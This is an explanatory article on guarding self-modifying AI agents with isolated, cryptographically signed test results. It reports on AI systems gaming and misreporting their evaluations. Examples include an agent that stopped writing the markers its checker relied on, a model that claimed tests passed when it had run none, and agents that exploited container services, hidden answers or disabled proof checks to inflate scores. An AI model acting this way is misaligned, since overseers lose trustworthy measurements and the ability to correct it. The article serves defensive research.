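# Signed Test Results from a Separate Trust Domain as a Gate on Self-Modifying Agents

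## What is a signed test gate, and what is it meant to stop?

A signed test gate is a safeguard for self-modifying AI agents, which rewrite their own code. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code around the model that holds its prompts, tools, control flow and memory. The agent edits its harness, tests the new version and switches to it if the test scores improve. The gate allows the switch only if a separate component has signed a passing test result with a cryptographic key that the agent cannot use.

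The gate is meant to stop a self-modifying agent from tampering with its own test results. An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit whatever produces its score, and once it does, its operators can't use a rising score as evidence of improvement. Moving the tests out of the agent's reach solves part of the problem. The result still has to get from the tests to the system that decides whether to accept the agent's changes, and the signature lets that system detect any change made to the result on the way.

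### From proofs to scores

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes the loop that these systems share: propose a change to the harness, run the changed version on tasks, evaluate the results, keep the winning version, and repeat. For a coding agent, the score is often just the number of tests passed. Because the loop chooses versions only by score, the test defines progress as well as measuring it, as Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who built one of these systems, point out.

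The idea of a program that rewrites itself began with a much stricter condition for accepting a rewrite. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that contains a proof searcher, a routine that generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs of their usefulness. The program executes a rewrite only once it has proved that

u(rewrite now) > u(leave the program as it is)

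where u is the expected sum of future rewards, with the cost of computation taken into account. The right-hand side covers everything the unmodified program might still find later, better rewrites included, so the proof also rules out that waiting would pay. The search code can extend a proof only through six fixed instructions, none of which can add a false theorem. As long as the axioms about the hardware, the environment and the rewards are true, a bogus proof of improvement cannot arise. The price is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, however real.

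*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for agents built on language models, it is impossible in practice to prove that a self-modification will help. Whether an extra testing tool helps a coding agent, for example, depends on how its model was trained and on the task. Their system uses benchmark results instead. It starts from one coding agent and builds an archive of descendants. In each round it picks a parent, the parent edits its own codebase to produce a child, and the system scores the child on a benchmark. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks in real Python repositories, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, measured on subsets of at most 200 tasks.

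The archive admits every child that compiles and can still edit code, so a low score alone does not shut a version out. The score does its work in the choice of parents. An agent with score α and n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and the system draws parents in proportion to w. An agent that really solves 48% of its tasks but has 60% against its name would get about 1.6 times the weight it deserves, and its descendants would fill the archive accordingly.

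The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists other variations on this scheme, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its descendants' performance, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it runs. Such systems tend to make more of the system editable. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the procedure that writes the edits editable too. They note that a fully self-referential system could also modify its own evaluation, though their experiments kept the evaluation fixed. Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine does replace its evaluators at intervals, but only with challengers that do better on a fixed set of real examples with known answers.

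*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that requires more evidence than a raw score but does not require a proof. It adopts a change only when fresh comparisons between the candidate and the current version pass a statistical threshold. The thresholds keep the chance of adopting any change that brings no improvement below a chosen level δ over the whole run. One way to do this is to allow an error probability of δ/[k(k+1)] at the k-th attempt, because these probabilities never add up to more than δ, however long the run lasts. This control is worthwhile because noise alone can make a change look like an improvement. In one simulation, where eight trial comparisons decided each adoption, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that was no improvement. The statistics hold only if the evaluator, the test data and the records of allowed error lie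 in a "protected verification layer" that no candidate can bypass or rewrite. The scheme's "certificate" is statistical and involves no cryptography.

Unlike a proof, which anyone can recheck step by step, a test score cannot be verified on its own. The number 0.60 in a file looks the same whether a sound test run or an edited line of code produced it, so the score's worth depends on who could alter the measurement.

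### One agent and 500 tasks

Suppose an agent that solves 250 of 500 coding tasks (50%) proposes a new version of itself. Its operators require the new version to solve at least 275 tasks (55%), because an unchanged agent would solve more than 250 by luck in nearly half of all reruns. If the agent has an independent 50% chance of solving each task, it would reach 275 in only about one in 70 reruns. The new version is actually slightly worse and would solve 240.

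In the simplest layout, the agent's own process starts the tests, counts the passes and writes the count to a score file, which the selection code then reads. The agent can edit every one of these steps. Wang and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a harness change that is harmless apart from two lines, which overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the harness saves it. The tests may have run correctly, but the saved score no longer matches their result. In the example, the file might show 300 for a version that solves 240 tasks, which would then replace one that solves 250.

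This can happen without the agent intending to cheat. The loop tries many edits and keeps those that raise the recorded score. It keeps an edit that breaks the counting in the agent's favour as readily as one that improves the agent, and later versions inherit the broken counter. When Wang and colleagues had a language model audit the released runs of several such systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, it flagged tampering in every system.

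The separated layout splits the same work among components that the agent cannot edit:

1. The agent stops, and the system copies out the files it has changed. This exact set of files is the candidate.
2. A runner, which is a fresh machine or container, executes the candidate on the 500 tasks and returns the outputs.
3. A trusted grader outside the runner holds the expected answers. It compares the outputs with them, counts 240 correct tasks and reaches the verdict: fail.
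4. A signer, which alone can use the private key, signs a statement that joins the verdict to a fingerprint of the candidate.
5. The gate checks the signature and the fingerprint. It admits the candidate only on a valid signed pass, so a missing or damaged statement has the same effect as a fail.

Steps 1 to 3 follow SplitBench, a framework for grading coding agents from *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026). It separates working on a solution, running it and judging it. Running is separate from judging because testing a candidate means running the agent's code, which may take over the machine it runs on. Houlamy and colleagues therefore treat the entire runner as untrusted and never let the expected answers into it. SplitBench reports its results to the people running the benchmark, but in a self-modification loop the results go to another program, which acts on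 whatever it receives. Steps 4 and 5 exist for that reason.

In computer security, a trust domain is a set of machines, accounts and keys under one authority, which outsiders cannot read or change except through defined channels. In the separated layout, the agent and its workspace are in one trust domain, and the grader, the signer and the gate are in another. The operators own the runner, but once candidate code starts running there, it is safest to treat the runner as part of the agent's domain.

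The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. When the agent scores itself, the base includes the agent, which defeats the purpose of testing it. Separation removes the agent but still leaves the isolation between the runner and the grader, the tests and their answers, the code of the grader, signer and gate, the private key, and the people who administer the system. Houlamy and colleagues list the isolation mechanism, the benchmark's authors and the framework's components as trusted. They acknowledge that agents have already escaped from containers but assume that patches will keep up, which is a generous assumption that much of the guarantee depends on.

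Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, draw much the same boundary, but to control what each new generation of an agent may spend and do. They keep the records of versions and permissions, and the component that enforces them, where the agent cannot modify them. A candidate's own report may count as evidence but can never activate the candidate.

### Digests and signatures

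The fingerprint in step 4 is a digest, a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from data of any length. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always give the same digest, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same digest. Zhu and Wang assume this last property. The gate can therefore compute the digest of the files it receives and compare it with the digest in the statement. If the two match, the statement is about these files. One digest can also cover a candidate with many files if it is computed from a list of the files and their digests. A digest alone doesn't prevent forgery, because the hash function is public and anyone who swaps the files can compute a new digest to match them.

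A public-key signature adds the missing link to a particular party. The signer has two matching keys, one private and one public. From the private key and a message it computes a short string, the signature. Anyone who has the public key can check whether a given signature belongs to a given message, yet the public key is useless for making signatures:

signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = yes or no

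Changing a single character of the message changes the signature check's answer from yes to no. In the example, the message is an attestation, a signed statement about an artifact identified by its digest, such as "candidate with digest d, 240 of 500, fail". A yes shows only that a party able to use the private key signed exactly this message, not that the message is true.

### Why either one alone fails

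Isolation keeps the agent from influencing the measurement, and the signature keeps anyone from altering or forging results between the grader and the gate.

Suppose the operators add a signature but leave the tests in the agent's own process. The edited harness reports 300 solved tasks to the signer, which cannot verify the count and signs "candidate with digest d, 300 of 500, pass". The digest matches and the signature is valid, so the gate admits a version that actually solves only 240 tasks.

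Now suppose instead that the tests run in isolation and the grader counts 240 correctly, but it saves an unsigned "fail" to a shared folder that the gate reads. Any process with write access to that folder can change the fail to a pass, or add a pass for a candidate that nobody tested. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluating AI agents, describes its current release as producing unsigned reports that "any party in the chain could edit", with digests and signatures still only planned.

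The signed statement has to include the digest. Suppose an earlier candidate solved 280 tasks and received a valid signed pass. If that statement read only "280 of 500, pass", it could accompany any later set of files, including the version that solves 240. With the digest in the statement, the gate compares it with the digest of the later files, finds that they differ and rejects the files.

Some arrangements do not need a signature. If the grader and the gate are parts of a single protected program, the verdict never leaves that program and nobody has a chance to alter it. Zhu and Wang allow for their trusted components to run as one isolated service, and their prototype has no public-key signatures; it assumes authentication, which a real deployment would have to provide. A signature becomes useful when the verdict passes through storage, message queues or networks to which others can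 write, or when someone wants to establish months later on what grounds a version took over. The first condition can easily arise by accident when the agent's regular work is to edit code and configuration files, since the verdict may pass through places the agent has permission to change.

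## Do self-modifying agents interfere with their own evaluation?

Self-modifying agents have interfered with their own evaluation in at least one experiment, and the edit that did so was published line by line. How often this happens is much less certain, because the available rates come from a language model that read the agents' edits and makes mistakes.

### The removed markers

The published edit comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that when the context grew very long, the model inside their agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log it wrote that six tests of Django, a Python web framework, had passed, although it had run none of them. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an announcement by the company that developed the system with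 a university lab, adds that such logs became part of the agent's context and that the agent later treated its changes as having passed their tests.

Zhang and colleagues then had the system try to fix the fault. They ran it for 150 rounds and scored each new agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that invents tool results on one task will probably do so on others. On each task, an agent earned one point if its log contained no invented tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. The agent's score was the average over the three tasks.

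To detect invented tool use, the harness wrote special markers into its record whenever a tool ran. A checker searched the model's plain text for these markers. A marker there meant the model had imitated the record of a tool call instead of making the call. The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves, and they were instructed to leave the markers alone.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the check. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, and later versions tried fixes such as deleting claims of tool use from the model's text when no tool had run. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not fixed the fault. Its last edit stopped the harness from writing the markers and stored each tool call in another format. The checker found no markers and so counted the log as clean. The edit could be mistaken for routine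 cleanup because a comment in the new code describes it as a switch to a "structured format instead of text markers".

Zhang and colleagues report that agents gamed the score less often when the checking code was hidden from them, but give no rates. Agent 114 did not need to touch the checker to game its score, because the checker relied on a record produced by the agent's own code, which the agent was free to change. Putting a checker out of an agent's reach therefore protects the score only if the evidence the checker uses is also out of reach.

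Sakana AI credits the discovery to the system's archive, which keeps the lineage of every change and let people trace the perfect score to the edit behind it. By then the system had already recorded the score, and because it favours high scorers as parents, agent 114 was more likely to pass on its edit. A false rise from 48% to 55%, like the one that would get the slightly worse version adopted in the 500-task example, also wouldn't invite the scrutiny that a perfect score after two modifications does.

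### Exploiting a measure and corrupting it

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) separates interfering with how a reward is computed or observed from exploiting a measure that works as designed but captures its designers' goal badly. The paper calls the interference wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. It counts wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the wider term for collecting reward through loopholes.

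The removed markers are a case of corruption. As an example of exploitation, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of self-improving agents, describes programs that store the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table. They pass all of those tests but fail completely on hidden ones. The survey also lists agents that copy the human programmers' fix from a repository's version history. It treats these shortcuts separately from tampering with graders, logs and memory.

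Exploitation requires a better measure, such as tests with fresh inputs, while corruption requires an architecture in which the agent does not control the measurement and cannot gain control of it. A signed test gate is a remedy for corruption. It would not stop the lookup table, which passes the visible tests even when they are run by a grader that has not been tampered with.

Africa and Ting also prove when corruption pays. In their model an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each round, and a reward one round later counts for only γ times as much, where γ is at least 0 and below 1. They assume that a manipulating action is always available and always yields the full reward of 1, while honest work yields at most r, which is less than 1. The most that all later rounds together can be worth is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ). An agent that manipulates in every round collects exactly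 that, so the two choices for the current round compare as follows:

manipulate now: 1 + γ/(1 − γ)

work honestly now: at most r + γ/(1 − γ)

The future terms cancel, so manipulation scores at least 1 − r more than honest work, regardless of how much the agent values the future. For a version that honestly solves 240 of 500 tasks, r is 0.48 and the advantage is at least 0.52. The proof assumes an ideal agent that finds the best action, so it doesn't predict what a particular model will discover. It does show that the incentive comes from the manipulating action being available, and the argument no longer applies without that action.

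To test the prediction, Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions. In Control, the reward was an external score. In Honest, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In Selfgrade, the model's own grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference in their results must come from using the grade as the reward.

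Summarization showed the largest effect. With Llama under Selfgrade, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. The gap between the average grade and the average quality was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, so more than half of the inflation appeared without any incentive. Linking the grade to the reward added roughly 0.37. Part of the 0.55 may come from how Africa and Ting measured quality. They used ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words. On arithmetic and film reviews, where right answers are clear, the Honest models showed almost no inflation or graded themselves too low.

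Models that inflated their own grades sometimes kept doing the task. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while overrating itself, so decent performance on a task is not evidence that a model scored itself honestly.

The experiment's setup is very different from a self-modifying coding agent. The training changed the models' weights, whereas the agents considered here edit code around a fixed model. Africa and Ting's models could also raise a grade by changing one number, while Agent 114 had to change the right part of its own code. The experiment does establish that ordinary training will push a model to manipulate a score it can easily change. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even without a direct reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy them.

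### An audit of released runs

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence in the published runs of existing systems. They use the term "harness tampering" for edits that produce illusory gains or break the integrity of the process without making the agent more capable. They classify each edit by which of five functional roles the changed code serves, including execution, evaluation and recording, and by which of seven obligations the edit violates. The obligations include authorization, completeness, provenance (a result's origin must be traceable), representational fidelity (records must match what happened) and procedural integrity (the process must run as prescribed).

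They first measured how well language models can find tampering. For this they took real harness changes from self-improving agents and planted pairs of edits in them, one that tampers and a benign counterpart that resembles it. In the classification task, an auditor decides whether tampering is present. In the localization task, it must also name the lines. Two figures describe its localization performance on each change, and the paper averages them over all changes:

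recall = planted tampering edits found / planted tampering edits

false-positive rate = planted benign edits flagged / planted benign edits

The published runs used GPT-5.6 Luna, which had a recall of 74.9% and a false-positive rate of 6.3%. Localization with Luna cost 3.2% as much as with the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna examined each iteration of the main runs separately, so the count probably excludes the side experiment with the markers.

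The audit covered four self-improving systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents, ADAS and AFlow. In ADAS, a fixed agent keeps designing new ones, while AFlow searches for better workflows. Wang and colleagues added ScientistOne, an automated research system, as a boundary case because its agents change their task workspaces and shared settings but do not evolve their own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent (average) |
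|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | no traceable lineage |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

Luna's findings are distributed differently in each system. In HyperAgents, 59% of the 425 findings concern evaluation code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% of the 166 findings concern recording, the function that agent 114 changed. In ADAS, 42% of the 145 findings concern execution. An auditor that checks only the scoring code would therefore miss many of these findings.

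The figure for HyperAgents needs careful interpretation, because the evaluation that ranks the agents was fixed in the HyperAgents experiments. An agent's harness can also contain evaluation code, such as a routine that checks an answer before submitting it. Weakening such a routine misleads the agent about its work, but the official score stays correct. A finding in "evaluation" therefore does not prove that a benchmark result was false.

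For the last column of the table, Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best agent and counted the findings still active in that agent. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still active in the final agent 80 to 100 iterations later. AFlow's runs last at most about 20 iterations, and several of its final agents had no findings in their ancestry.

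The averages don't establish that tampering helped these agents win. The Darwin Gödel Machine averages 1.18 findings per iteration, so three typical modifications add up to about 3.5. An agent with three or more modifications could carry that many even if tampering had no effect on its selection. The inheritance figures do show that selecting by score does not remove such edits once an agent has them.

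### How far to trust the rates

Luna's errors could account for part of every rate. If an iteration contains k benign edits that look like tampering, and Luna errs on each independently, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − (1 − 0.063)^k

For ten such edits this comes to 48%. About three edits per iteration would be enough to produce AFlow's entire rate of 18.3%, and about five would produce ScientistOne's 29.6%. Matching the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate would take about 15, HyperAgents' about 20 and ADAS's about 29. The low rates could therefore consist largely of false alarms, but the high ones are harder to explain this way unless the changes are very large.

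This calculation probably overstates the problem for ordinary code, because Wang and colleagues built the benign edits to resemble tampering. An auditor should be less likely to mistake a renamed variable or a new search tool for tampering. But their false-positive rate counts only flags on the planted benign edits and leaves out false flags on other lines of the same change. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so some iterations it passed as clean may not be. These errors run in opposite directions, and the results on planted edits don't show their net effect in real runs.

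Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's localization predictions by hand and describe the check in their supplement, but the published percentages include every iteration that Luna flagged, without correcting for its errors. Until people have confirmed a random sample of findings from each system, 63.1% is best read as the share of iterations that one model flagged as suspicious.

The ranking in the table may also partly reflect the size of each system's steps, because an iteration is whatever the system treats as one step. A step that rewrites a whole agent gives an auditor more to flag, rightly or wrongly, than a step that adjusts one prompt.

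Even a correct finding doesn't establish the agent's intent, because the taxonomy classifies edits only by what they do. A logging change that drops error messages breaks completeness whether the model wanted to hide failures or to shorten the log. This may explain why Sakana AI, after reviewing its own experiments, described the modifications as "focused solely on improving coding capabilities", while Luna flagged most iterations of the same system. Anyone who claims that agents cheat has to show intent. Intent hardly matters for a gate, since a wrong score admits the wrong version either way.

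### Could an auditor replace separation?

If language models can recognize tampering, operators might have a model read every edit before adoption instead of using the separate machines. In tests with planted edits, Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% classification accuracy. Finding the offending lines in a change is harder. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best recall on that task, at 86.7%, with false alarms on about 9% of the benign edits.

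A self-modification loop gives the auditor many chances to fail. If recall is 86.7% and errors are again assumed to be independent, the chance of missing at least one of n tampering edits is 1 − 0.867^n, or 51% for five edits and 94% for twenty. One missed edit may be enough, given how long early edits stayed in the winning lineages. Sol would also wrongly flag about 62% of clean candidates if each contained ten benign look-alikes.

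Real errors are unlikely to be independent, which makes matters worse. An auditor that misses a certain kind of edit will tend to miss it every time. If the loop adopts only edits that the auditor passes, it will find and keep tampering that the auditor cannot recognize, by the same trial and error that finds edits that raise the score. Recall was measured on edits that researchers planted, not on edits that a search had selected for their ability to evade the auditor.

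The operators also cannot simply make the auditor stricter. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for this task and raised its recall from 48.2% to 83.4%, but the trained model also flagged 81.2% of the benign edits. They consider it useful for a first screening but unfit to audit alone.

If the grading script is in separate storage that the agent cannot write to, the agent's edits to it fail whether or not anyone would recognize them as tampering. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* distinguishes read-only isolation enforced by the operating system, which blocks direct tampering with graders and logs, from tracking where memories and learned rules came from, which mainly detects tampering. The protection is only as reliable as the isolation, and it covers only what lies outside the candidate.

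That protection does not cover the removed markers, because the candidate's own harness wrote the record used for scoring. The operators could extend the separation to this evidence by using a component outside the candidate to record tool calls. An auditor is most useful for monitoring what must stay inside the candidate, such as the agent's private checks and memory. It can flag suspicious edits there for a person to review, and an edit it misses still cannot rewrite the grader.

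## How can tests run where the agent cannot change them?

Operators can separate an agent from its tests with barriers that range in strength from a separate process on the same machine to a separate cloud account. They need a barrier while the agent edits its files, and again while the test runner executes the finished candidate, because the candidate is the agent's own code. Every barrier blocks some routes to the tests, but the agent and the tests still share something, and a flaw in what they share can let the agent reach the tests.

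### Six layers of separation

With no barrier, the test program loads the candidate's code into its own process, so both use the same memory. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents exploit benchmarks, describes a run in which the agent had to write a program that marks answers to mathematics problems. Once loaded, the submitted code searched the test program's memory for the expected verdict. Running the candidate as a separate process prevents this, because the operating system keeps the memory of different processes apart. However, both processes normally belong to the same user account and have the same rights to files, so the candidate can still rewrite the tests or the score file.

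A separate user account blocks that route because the operating system checks every file access against the account's permissions. The two accounts still share the network, the machine's services and the kernel, which is the core of the operating system and enforces those permissions. One account may also expose more to the other than the operators expect. GitHub warns that some jobs pass passwords on the command line, where another job on the same machine can read them in the list of running processes.

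Shared services can be a bigger problem because a privileged service may carry out requests from anyone. In another run from the BenchShield study, the agent's restricted account could not write to the folder that held the graded output. The agent found that the service managing its container accepted requests without a password, and used that service to bypass the restriction and write the file. A later validity check rejected the file, so the agent gained no points.

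The operators can also give the candidate its own view of the filesystem, with only chosen folders and read-only tests. The candidate can still read those tests, so the expected answers must be kept out of the view. The kernel and the network remain shared, and often so does the software that runs the tests. An unchanged test can give a wrong result if the library it calls has changed. Zheng and colleagues found that read-only task files would not have prevented this, or writes through running services.

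A fresh container discards any changes that earlier code made to installed packages, because it starts from an image, a saved copy of a filesystem. It also has its own view of files, processes and network. But all containers on a machine share its kernel, and often folders and download caches too. They also depend on the service that starts and stops them. GitHub points out that a job that can reach this service's control channel can inspect other containers and run commands in them.

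A fresh virtual machine has its own kernel, so a candidate that compromises the kernel takes over only that machine. To get further, it would have to compromise the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical computer among virtual machines. The machines still share hardware. They may also share a network, a cache or a password, and any of these can connect two virtual machines as easily as two containers.

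The last layer is a separate cloud account, which limits what the candidate can do with any passwords or other credentials it finds. A cloud account determines who may start machines, read storage and use keys. If the runner and the grader are two virtual machines in one account, a credential found on the runner may allow the candidate to replace the grader without breaking any barrier between the machines. GitHub tells operators to check whether a runner can reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which can supply such credentials. If the grader and the signer are in another account, credentials from the runner's account give no access there unless someone has granted it. Both accounts still depend on the provider, on any administrator with access to both, and on the channel that carries the candidate between them.

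These layers can be combined. For example, a candidate can run under a restricted account in a fresh virtual machine without credentials, while the grader and the signer run in another cloud account. A container alone is a weak barrier because agents have already escaped from them.

### Handing over the candidate

The candidate itself has to cross the barrier, and a careless handover lets other things cross with it. A careful one has six steps:

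1. The system stops the agent. It ends every process that the agent started and withdraws the agent's write access, so that no file can change between copying and testing.
2. A component outside the agent's trust domain copies the declared files. These are the files that the operators allow a new version to change, such as prompts, tools and control code.
3. The same component rejects the candidate if it contains anything outside the allowed paths, including a link that leads out of them. If it silently dropped the extra files instead, the tested version would differ from the one the agent had prepared. The system computes the digest from this copy, and the gate later admits the same copy.
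4. The system places the copy on a clean image, which the operators built beforehand from fixed versions of the operating system, the libraries and the task inputs.
5. The runner executes the candidate without network access.
6. The system copies out the results as data and destroys the runner together with its disk.

Running the tests in a clean image removes the need to scan the agent's workspace for harmful changes. Zheng and colleagues found that the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success 76% of the way through, after the agent had done legitimate work. A scan before the run would have missed these attempts, and a scan afterwards would have to recognize every harmful change to every installed package. The clean image should also leave out the repository's version history, because agents have copied the human programmers' fixes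 from it.

Step 5 needs an exception for most self-modifying agents, because their harness calls a language model that runs elsewhere. The operators can send these calls through a relay outside the runner that connects only to one fixed model. If the relay also holds the model's access key, the candidate never receives it. The operators also have to turn off any web search built into the model service, because it would restore the network access that step 5 removed.

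Isolating the runner does not stop an agent from using answers it collected earlier. In a task on matching customer records, one agent in the BenchShield study found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers, converted them into the required format and passed all ten tests. A self-modifying agent with network access could store such answers in its candidate, where they would pass through the handover as ordinary data. Operators therefore also have to restrict network access while the agent edits, or use tasks whose answers have never been public.

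Code and settings in the declared files can do more harm than copied answers. One benchmark task asked for a proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. The agent submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that switched off this check. An isolated verifier rebuilt the project from scratch, applied the submission, including that setting, and gave it full marks. Zheng and colleagues argue that forbidding this one setting would not fix the underlying problem. A broader remedy is to load every setting that controls a check from the clean image and prevent the candidate from overriding it.

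In a robotics task from the same study, the agent submitted only one file, a program that generates movements. When the verifier ran it, the program rewrote the verifier's model of the robot so that the parts weighed almost nothing and almost any movement could pass the physical checks. The agent never touched the model directly, but its program ran with the verifier's permissions. A self-modifying agent's candidate always contains code, so no list of allowed paths makes it harmless, and operators should expect it to do anything the runner permits.

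### Where the workflow file comes from

Many software teams already use continuous integration (CI), which could carry out this handover. A CI service automatically tests every proposed change by starting a runner, fetching the changed code and running the jobs listed in a workflow file. A self-modifying agent can submit its candidate as a pull request, the usual form of a proposed change. But the workflow file is normally in the same repository as the code, so a pull request can also change how it is tested.

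GitHub's CI service, GitHub Actions, has two triggers for pull requests that handle this differently. With the `pull_request` trigger, the service uses the workflow file with the pull request's changes applied. Anyone can open a pull request from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the service gives jobs for these pull requests only a read-only access token and withholds other secrets (stored passwords and keys). These limits protect the repository, but a candidate could still change the workflow so that it reports a pass without running any of the 500 tasks.

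Since 8 December 2025, `pull_request_target` has always used the workflow file from the repository's default branch, the main line of the code, which a pull request cannot change by itself. Before then, the file could come from any branch the pull request asked to change. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) reports that attackers exploited outdated workflows on other branches after developers had fixed the default branch and thought the problem solved.

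A job that runs from the protected workflow file also receives the repository's secrets, and its token may allow writing. This is safe while the workflow only inspects the proposed change. If the workflow fetches the candidate and runs it, the candidate's code can use the secrets. GitHub attributes several supply-chain attacks to this mistake. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard step for fetching code that refuses the common forms of this mistake by default. GitHub also plans to block the whole trigger from 2 December 2026 in public repositories that have no policy of their own. The block will not cover private repositories, where many operators would keep an agent, and the new step does not cover code that a workflow fetches by other means.

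Testing a candidate requires a workflow that the candidate cannot change and a job that runs the candidate without secrets. Operators can get both by keeping the workflow in a separate repository that the agent's account cannot write to. This workflow fetches the candidate and runs it with at most a read-only token. A second workflow, on another machine, grades the runner's outputs. It never executes anything from the candidate and treats the outputs as untrusted data, as GitHub advises for files uploaded by other workflows.

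The repository that runs candidates should contain no secrets. According to GitHub's guidance, anyone with write access to a repository can read every secret configured there, and jobs in the same workflow can interfere with one another. In its plans for 2026, GitHub (2026) acknowledges that secrets shared across a whole repository or organization are hard to use safely. Other CI services, such as GitLab's, have their own triggers and defaults, so operators also need to check which version of the workflow file a test run uses on those services.

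### Runners and caches that outlive a test

A persistent runner, one that tests many candidates in turn, can give one candidate credit for another's work. Suppose a version that solves 280 of the 500 tasks leaves its solutions on the runner's disk. A later version that would solve only 240 on its own finds and returns them. The grader, which nobody has tampered with, correctly counts 280 and passes the later version on the earlier one's work.

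GitHub's own runners execute each job in a clean, isolated virtual machine. Self-hosted runners don't guarantee this, and untrusted code can permanently compromise them. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security foundation, recommends destroying the runner environment after every job and storing no sensitive data on the machine. GitHub cautions that automatic destruction may be less effective than intended, because a runner may accept more than one job before it is destroyed. GitHub's "just-in-time" runners accept at most one job, but anything that job leaves behind can persist if operators reuse the hardware without cleaning it. Charmhub's *How to comply with security requirements* describes a stricter setup, in which management software puts each self-hosted runner in its own single-use virtual machine.

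A shared cache can undo the benefit of single-use runners because it carries files from one run to the next. According to GitHub's caching documentation, when a job requests cached files, GitHub searches the current branch's cache first and then the default branch's. A harmful file in the default branch's cache could therefore reach runs on every other branch. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced in June 2026 that workflows that outsiders can trigger may read the default branch's cache but no longer write to it.

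That restriction protects the default branch more than it protects successive candidates from each other. Runs triggered by `pull_request` can still write to a cache outside the default branch, so if an agent submits several versions through one pull request, an earlier version may be able to save files that a later one restores. These runs can also still read caches, so expected answers must never enter one. The simplest choice for testing candidates is to use no cache and put the necessary libraries in the clean image.

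### Two routes need two defences

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how well individual defences work. Their agents try to improve a machine-learning program in a workspace that also contains the evaluation script and the held-out test data. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, recognizing images and judging the sentiment of sentences. An agent can inflate its score by changing the evaluation script or by training the program on the test data.

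The experiment compares four regimes. In the first, the agent may edit the evaluation and the training program may read everything. The second locks the evaluator by taking the score from an untouched copy outside the agent's workspace, though the agent can still edit the copy inside it. The third denies the training program access to the held-out data but leaves the evaluator editable. The fourth combines both defences.

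Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks that tried both routes, with 120 episodes per regime for each of two language models. With no defence, both attacks succeeded every time. Locking the evaluator stopped all the tampering but none of the data leaks, and denying data access did the reverse. Only the two defences together stopped both attacks, in all 120 episodes with each model. These results show that the two routes are independent, but they are weaker evidence about other attacks, because repeating a script 120 times mainly confirms that a defence blocks that script.

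The access rule also has a known gap. The system monitors file access from inside the process that runs the training code, so it can miss reads by a second process that this code starts. Atinafu and Cohen suggest having the operating system enforce the rule, which would correspond to the account and filesystem layers above.

In a second experiment, the agents were told only to improve the score. They tried to change the evaluation in 50% of episodes and never read the held-out data during training. They compromised the reported score in half of all episodes when the evaluator was editable and in none when it was locked. The locked regimes lengthened the median episode by 25 to 31%, partly because these agents triggered repeated evaluations, each with extra trusted checks. In control episodes where the agent changed nothing, the full set of defences added only about 2%.

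The 50% figure needs caution because it pools equal numbers of episodes from two agent designs, and the published results do not give a rate for each. If one design changed the evaluator every time and the other never did, the pooled rate would be exactly 50% whichever model was used. The figure would then reflect one agent's design and would be weak evidence of how often agents tamper in general. The definition of an attempt is also broad, since any edit to the evaluation script counts.

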